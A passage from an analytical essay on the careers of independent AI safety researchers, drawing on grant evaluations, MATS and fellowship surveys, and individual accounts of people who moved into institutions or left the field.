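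Cover letters are short and employers don't expect original research in them, so studies of research papers are closer evidence. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of getting through peer review in papers without signs of AI writing, but a lower chance in papers with them. The detection method was imperfect and the AI models were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may be quite different now. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 health informatics articles, cautions that AI-assisted writing isn't simply a mark of worse scholarship. An employer who rejected every AI-assisted paper would lose some good researchers.

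### What is still hard to fake

Applicants can generate text more easily than they can get other people to rely on their work. On Freelancer.com, employers responded to the AI tool by looking more at workers' histories. Cui and colleagues found that the link between replies and a worker's reputation score, which comes from past clients' reviews, grew by 22%. In research, the nearest equivalent is probably a code library that other groups use. Suppose half of the strong applicants with a result could point to such users, and only one in twenty of the other applicants with a result could. An applicant with both a result and users would then be more than 85% likely to be strong, even if AI-written results were widespread.

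Evidence that is hard to fake can still be a poor measure of ability. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. Relying on a track record also favours people who already have one, which is a problem for someone in the first year of independent work.

Replication by another group should also remain good evidence, because it tests the result rather than the writing. In 2026 arXiv introduced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as citations to papers that don't exist and leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers. Nobody could reproduce a result whose numbers were never measured. It is less clear how much weight employers give to replications, and few groups will spend a month checking a stranger's work. A researcher can make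 replication easier by publishing the data and code that runs without help.

AI safety employers already trusted references from collaborators more than any other evidence, and AI-written text gives them more reason to rely on those references. Even Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his new team, Dovetail, preferred applicants he already knew. He told Transformer that choosing them was "so much easier" because he had to vet strangers from the internet. Public writing can also help, since Wentworth found that posts and comments eventually lead to social connections. He warned that this takes quite a long time, especially for people outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and a one-year grant may end first.

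## Where independent researchers went next

Nobody seems to have published a full list of independent AI safety researchers and the jobs they went on to. The evidence consists of an evaluation of some early grants, several surveys by a programme with an interest in good results, and public accounts of individual careers.

### Following up the grants

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed 23 grants worth about $800,000 in total from two of the LTFF's early rounds. He briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then rated how the project had gone. Six had gone better than expected, five about as well as expected, and three less well than hoped, while three had been unsuccessful. He found very little information on the remaining six, which had received 36% of the money.

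At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations. If all six grants with unknown outcomes did too, the total would be 17 (74%). Sempere estimated the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than his count of grants implies but close to the share of the money that went to successful projects.

At first Sempere was inclined to treat the projects he couldn't trace as failures. When he followed up on some of them, he found that a few had produced work that was illegible, unpublished or hard to find. This is the best direct evidence that a stranger searching online can wrongly assume that work they haven't seen was never done. Employers are better placed than Sempere was, however, because they have the applicant's CV and can ask the applicant about it.

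The evaluation covers only projects, so it doesn't show how many grantees later found jobs or stayed independent. Some of the grants weren't for research, including one for YouTube videos about alignment and another for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better, which is discouraging for people who want a grant to try research for the first time.

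In 2023 the LTFF's managers planned to evaluate their upskilling grants retrospectively, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias. They don't appear to have published any results before the fund closed. An outsider evaluating the grants now would have trouble finding all the recipients. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants paid out between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees, equal to about a sixth of that number, asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

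### What happened after MATS

The closest thing to a survey of grant-funded researchers is MATS's follow-up of the 36 fellows who stayed on for a four-month extension in spring 2024. They had to secure their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. They weren't entirely independent, because they still had mentors, though they usually saw them less often, and research managers who helped them plan their work.

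About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 fellows said what they were doing. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no job. One had co-founded a new organisation. MATS gives two figures for those at established safety organisations, 6% in its summary and about 17% later, which would be one person or three. Since half the group didn't answer, the number without a job could in principle have been anywhere from 3 to 21.

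Many of these people would rather have had a job. In a separate survey near the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 respondents aimed to join an existing organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models) and then did so. One person got a technical job at such a lab, but not in safety.

Employers' difficulty in judging research doesn't explain this very well. About three-quarters of the fellows had published their research in some form, and between 43% and 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, depending on which of MATS's two descriptions of the figure is right. The extension also required a mentor's endorsement, so they had the kind of referee safety employers say they want. MATS pointed instead to a shortage of positions, a lack of backup plans, difficulty moving from a supervised programme into industry,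 and gaps in technical skill or research experience. If people with papers and referees had this much trouble, an independent researcher's failure to find a job is weak evidence that employers couldn't judge the work.

A larger survey gives a somewhat better picture. In early to mid-2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. The figures don't separate people who liked being independent from people who couldn't get hired. At least one respondent seemed unable to get hired, having applied for years to every AI safety position that fitted their constraints. They had also tried living on short-term grants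 and found it too stressful.

With response rates of around 50%, selection effects could be large. Suppose 100 people finish a programme and 40 of them find good jobs. If 80% of those with good jobs answer the survey, but only 30% of the others do, the organisers will hear from 32 successful people and 18 others, and report a success rate of 64% when the real figure is 40%. Nobody knows whether the gap in response rates at MATS was this large, but people who are embarrassed about how things went have a reason not to reply.

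### Comparing fellowships

MATS, a mentored fellowship, reported on its website in 2026 that about 80% of its alumni stay in the field and that it had trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. In an earlier announcement, MATS gave the same percentage for alumni who had finished before 2025 and said that 10% had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active.

Christopher Clay also arrived at about 80%, for a wider group. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. He warned that he had produced the figure quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment of what counted as AI safety work. His sample is also a problem because it includes some current participants and leaves out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have left the field may be less likely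 to mention it.

The share of people with an employer could also be much lower than the 80% retention rate, if that rate counts independent research as MATS's earlier survey did in 2024. In that survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but more than a third of them were independent researchers. Clay found that 11% of his sample had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, another of the nine programmes. Some of these people were presumably still trying to get a first job.

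| Group | Number counted | Coverage | In jobs or study | Still independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF grants of 2018–19 (Sempere) | 23 grants | Five others left out over conflicts of interest | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Alumni surveyed in 2024 (MATS) | 72 people | 46% responded | 49% in alignment jobs or internships | 29% |
| Extension fellows, late 2024 (MATS) | 18 people | 50% responded | 22% in PhDs, 6% or 17% at safety organisations | 33% |
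| Nine fellowships (Clay) | 647 people | Only those who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn | About 80% in AI safety, including any independents | Not separated |

A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents but is hard to use as evidence about job placement. MATS describes the sample as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The survey's table shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. The answers about how MATS had helped are more informative. Thirty-two people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Independent researchers can improve their skills alone, but they would struggle to get the other three without a programme or employer.

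None of this shows that a fellowship would have helped the same person more than an independent year. Fellowships choose from large pools of applicants, and many of the people they accept would have done well anyway. Many people also do both a fellowship and independent research. The extension fellows lived on the same kind of grants as independent researchers, and a third of those who replied went on to work independently.

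### People who moved into institutions

Most of the well-known successes had strong credentials before they became independent. Neel Nanda had worked on interpretability at Anthropic. While independent, he worked out how a small neural network did a type of arithmetic and built TransformerLens, a code library used by other interpretability researchers. He then joined Google DeepMind. Alexander Turner, whom the LTFF funded several times, had a computer science PhD and had published at major conferences. While independent, he helped develop a way of steering language models by changing their internal activity. He also went to Google DeepMind. Both produced work that people could check, but we can't infer much from either case about someone whose only credential is a series of posts.

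Marius Hobbhahn had a PhD in machine learning and had done independent alignment research when he joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23. He published several pieces on interpretability on LessWrong, then helped start Apollo Research, so he didn't have to persuade an employer to hire him. On the MATS website, he says Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the programme. Founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let Apollo's founders see each other's research progress before committing. His public writing may have helped, but he credits working near other people.

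Joseph Bloom is closer to the typical grantee. He had degrees in computational biology and statistics when he got his six-month LTFF grant. He later joined MATS, where Nanda was his mentor, and he now leads the model transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Along the way he maintained TransformerLens and wrote another code library, SAE Lens, so an employer could look at his code, see that others relied on it, and ask a well-known researcher about him. The grant seems to have been a useful early step, but it's impossible to tell how he would have done with it alone.

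Jay Bailey's account offers a rare before-and-after comparison. After MATS, Bailey got funding for a project with a collaborator from the programme, and reported getting significantly further in organisations' hiring processes than before. Bailey's biography on the MATS website now includes a job at the UK AI Security Institute. The improvement could have come from better skills, the collaborator or the MATS name, and a programme's own website is unlikely to feature people who weren't helped by any of these.

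Coefficient Giving profiles four recipients of its transition funding. All four later did work related to AI safety or governance, but none spent the grant working alone on original research. Alexandra Souly, then a software engineer at Microsoft, used hers for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and a summer of preparation. While studying, she worked with PhD students and co-authored a workshop paper. She then interned at a Berkeley research centre, where she co-authored StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how easily people can get AI models to ignore their safeguards, before joining the UK AI Security Institute.

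Bryce Cai planned to work alone. He had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a start-up that made biology software, and he received a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety. He meant to work through introductory projects, but instead took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. He built a test there of how well AI agents can use biology tools to design proteins, and the internship led to a full-time job. Cai thinks his move into the field would have taken several months longer without the grant. It gave him the freedom to accept the internship, and his employer saw him work before hiring him, so being hard to judge was never much of a problem for him.

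The Long-Term Future Fund reported a similar result for a student whose grant replaced income from part-time jobs. He published several papers, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to and finished his degree early. But he was still at a university, and presumably had professors who could write his references.

Funders chose these examples and had little reason to profile someone who spent a year on a grant and then went back to their old job. The examples show that a personal grant needn't ruin a career and can lead to a very good one, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

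### People who got stuck or left

Accounts of poor outcomes are fewer and usually less detailed. Two come from comments on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, written after the collapse of FTX had made funding scarce. One commenter felt they had sacrificed income and career capital by doing alignment research full time. They said they would be much more effective in a group, with people to share the routine coding and a reviewer to point out mistakes. They didn't say that employers had dismissed their work, and they thought they could return to mainstream machine learning. Their complaint sounds more like one about lost productivity and missed experience than about work that employers found hard to judge.

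The other commenter had spent nine months building skills and then a few months as an independent researcher in London. They came close to getting jobs at DeepMind and Conjecture, an AI safety company, but got neither. An applicant who gets that far has probably convinced someone that their work deserves attention, so being hard to judge is unlikely to be the main reason for the rejections. Either strong competition or slower progress would be enough to explain them. The commenter had found it hard to build research skills without feedback from more experienced people, and to know when to give up on an idea, which could have slowed their progress. Neither commenter's later career is known, and both may have done well.

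A former MATS participant said that many people in their cohort had received grants to continue their research after the programme, and that relatively little seemed to have come of the grants. The participant gave no figures, but as a researcher in the field was better able to judge the work than most employers would be. If the assessment is right, the problem was weak output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the extension survey, in which three-quarters of fellows published something, because people can publish papers that nobody else builds on. The participant, who had also benefited from early-career funding, still wanted funders to make more such grants, apparently because a few big successes could justify many disappointments.

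The most detailed account of leaving is rmoehn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in southern Japan, far from the main research centres, and could not move for family reasons. He had been trying to get into the field since 2016 and had applied unsuccessfully to Ought, an AI research organisation. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. He wrote software for experiments on Christiano's approach to alignment, listed 23 possible research projects and studied the basics of machine learning for the third time. When the money ended, he applied to two funds, including the LTFF, and both turned him down.

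Lapsed funding forced the decision, but there were underlying causes. rmoehn thought his results hadn't been obviously good enough to persuade Christiano, who could understand the work as well as anyone, to continue. He blamed gaps in his mathematics and machine learning, dawdling that he controlled too late, and a habit of jumping between subjects and starting from scratch each time. He also hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. This was partly a legibility problem, since a trusted referee might have seen promise that his results didn't show. But by his own account, a better-informed reader would still have found the output thin.

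In March 2020 he planned to look for work in software, which he enjoyed more because he could tell when a program worked. He said he had learned a lot and built relationships that would make him more useful later. By October he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects. A note with the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* suggests he later joined Ashgro, an organisation that sponsors projects in the field.

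Organisers easily lose track of former participants, as happened at AI Safety Camp. In the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, one of the camp's organisers realised that they had missed two of the four alumni working at Apollo Research. They added another participant's story to a list of anecdotes, asked for negative experiences too, and hoped that a survey by Arb Research, a consultancy, would give a fuller picture. Organisers who could miss successful alumni at a well-known safety organisation were even less likely to know about someone who had gone back to an ordinary software job.
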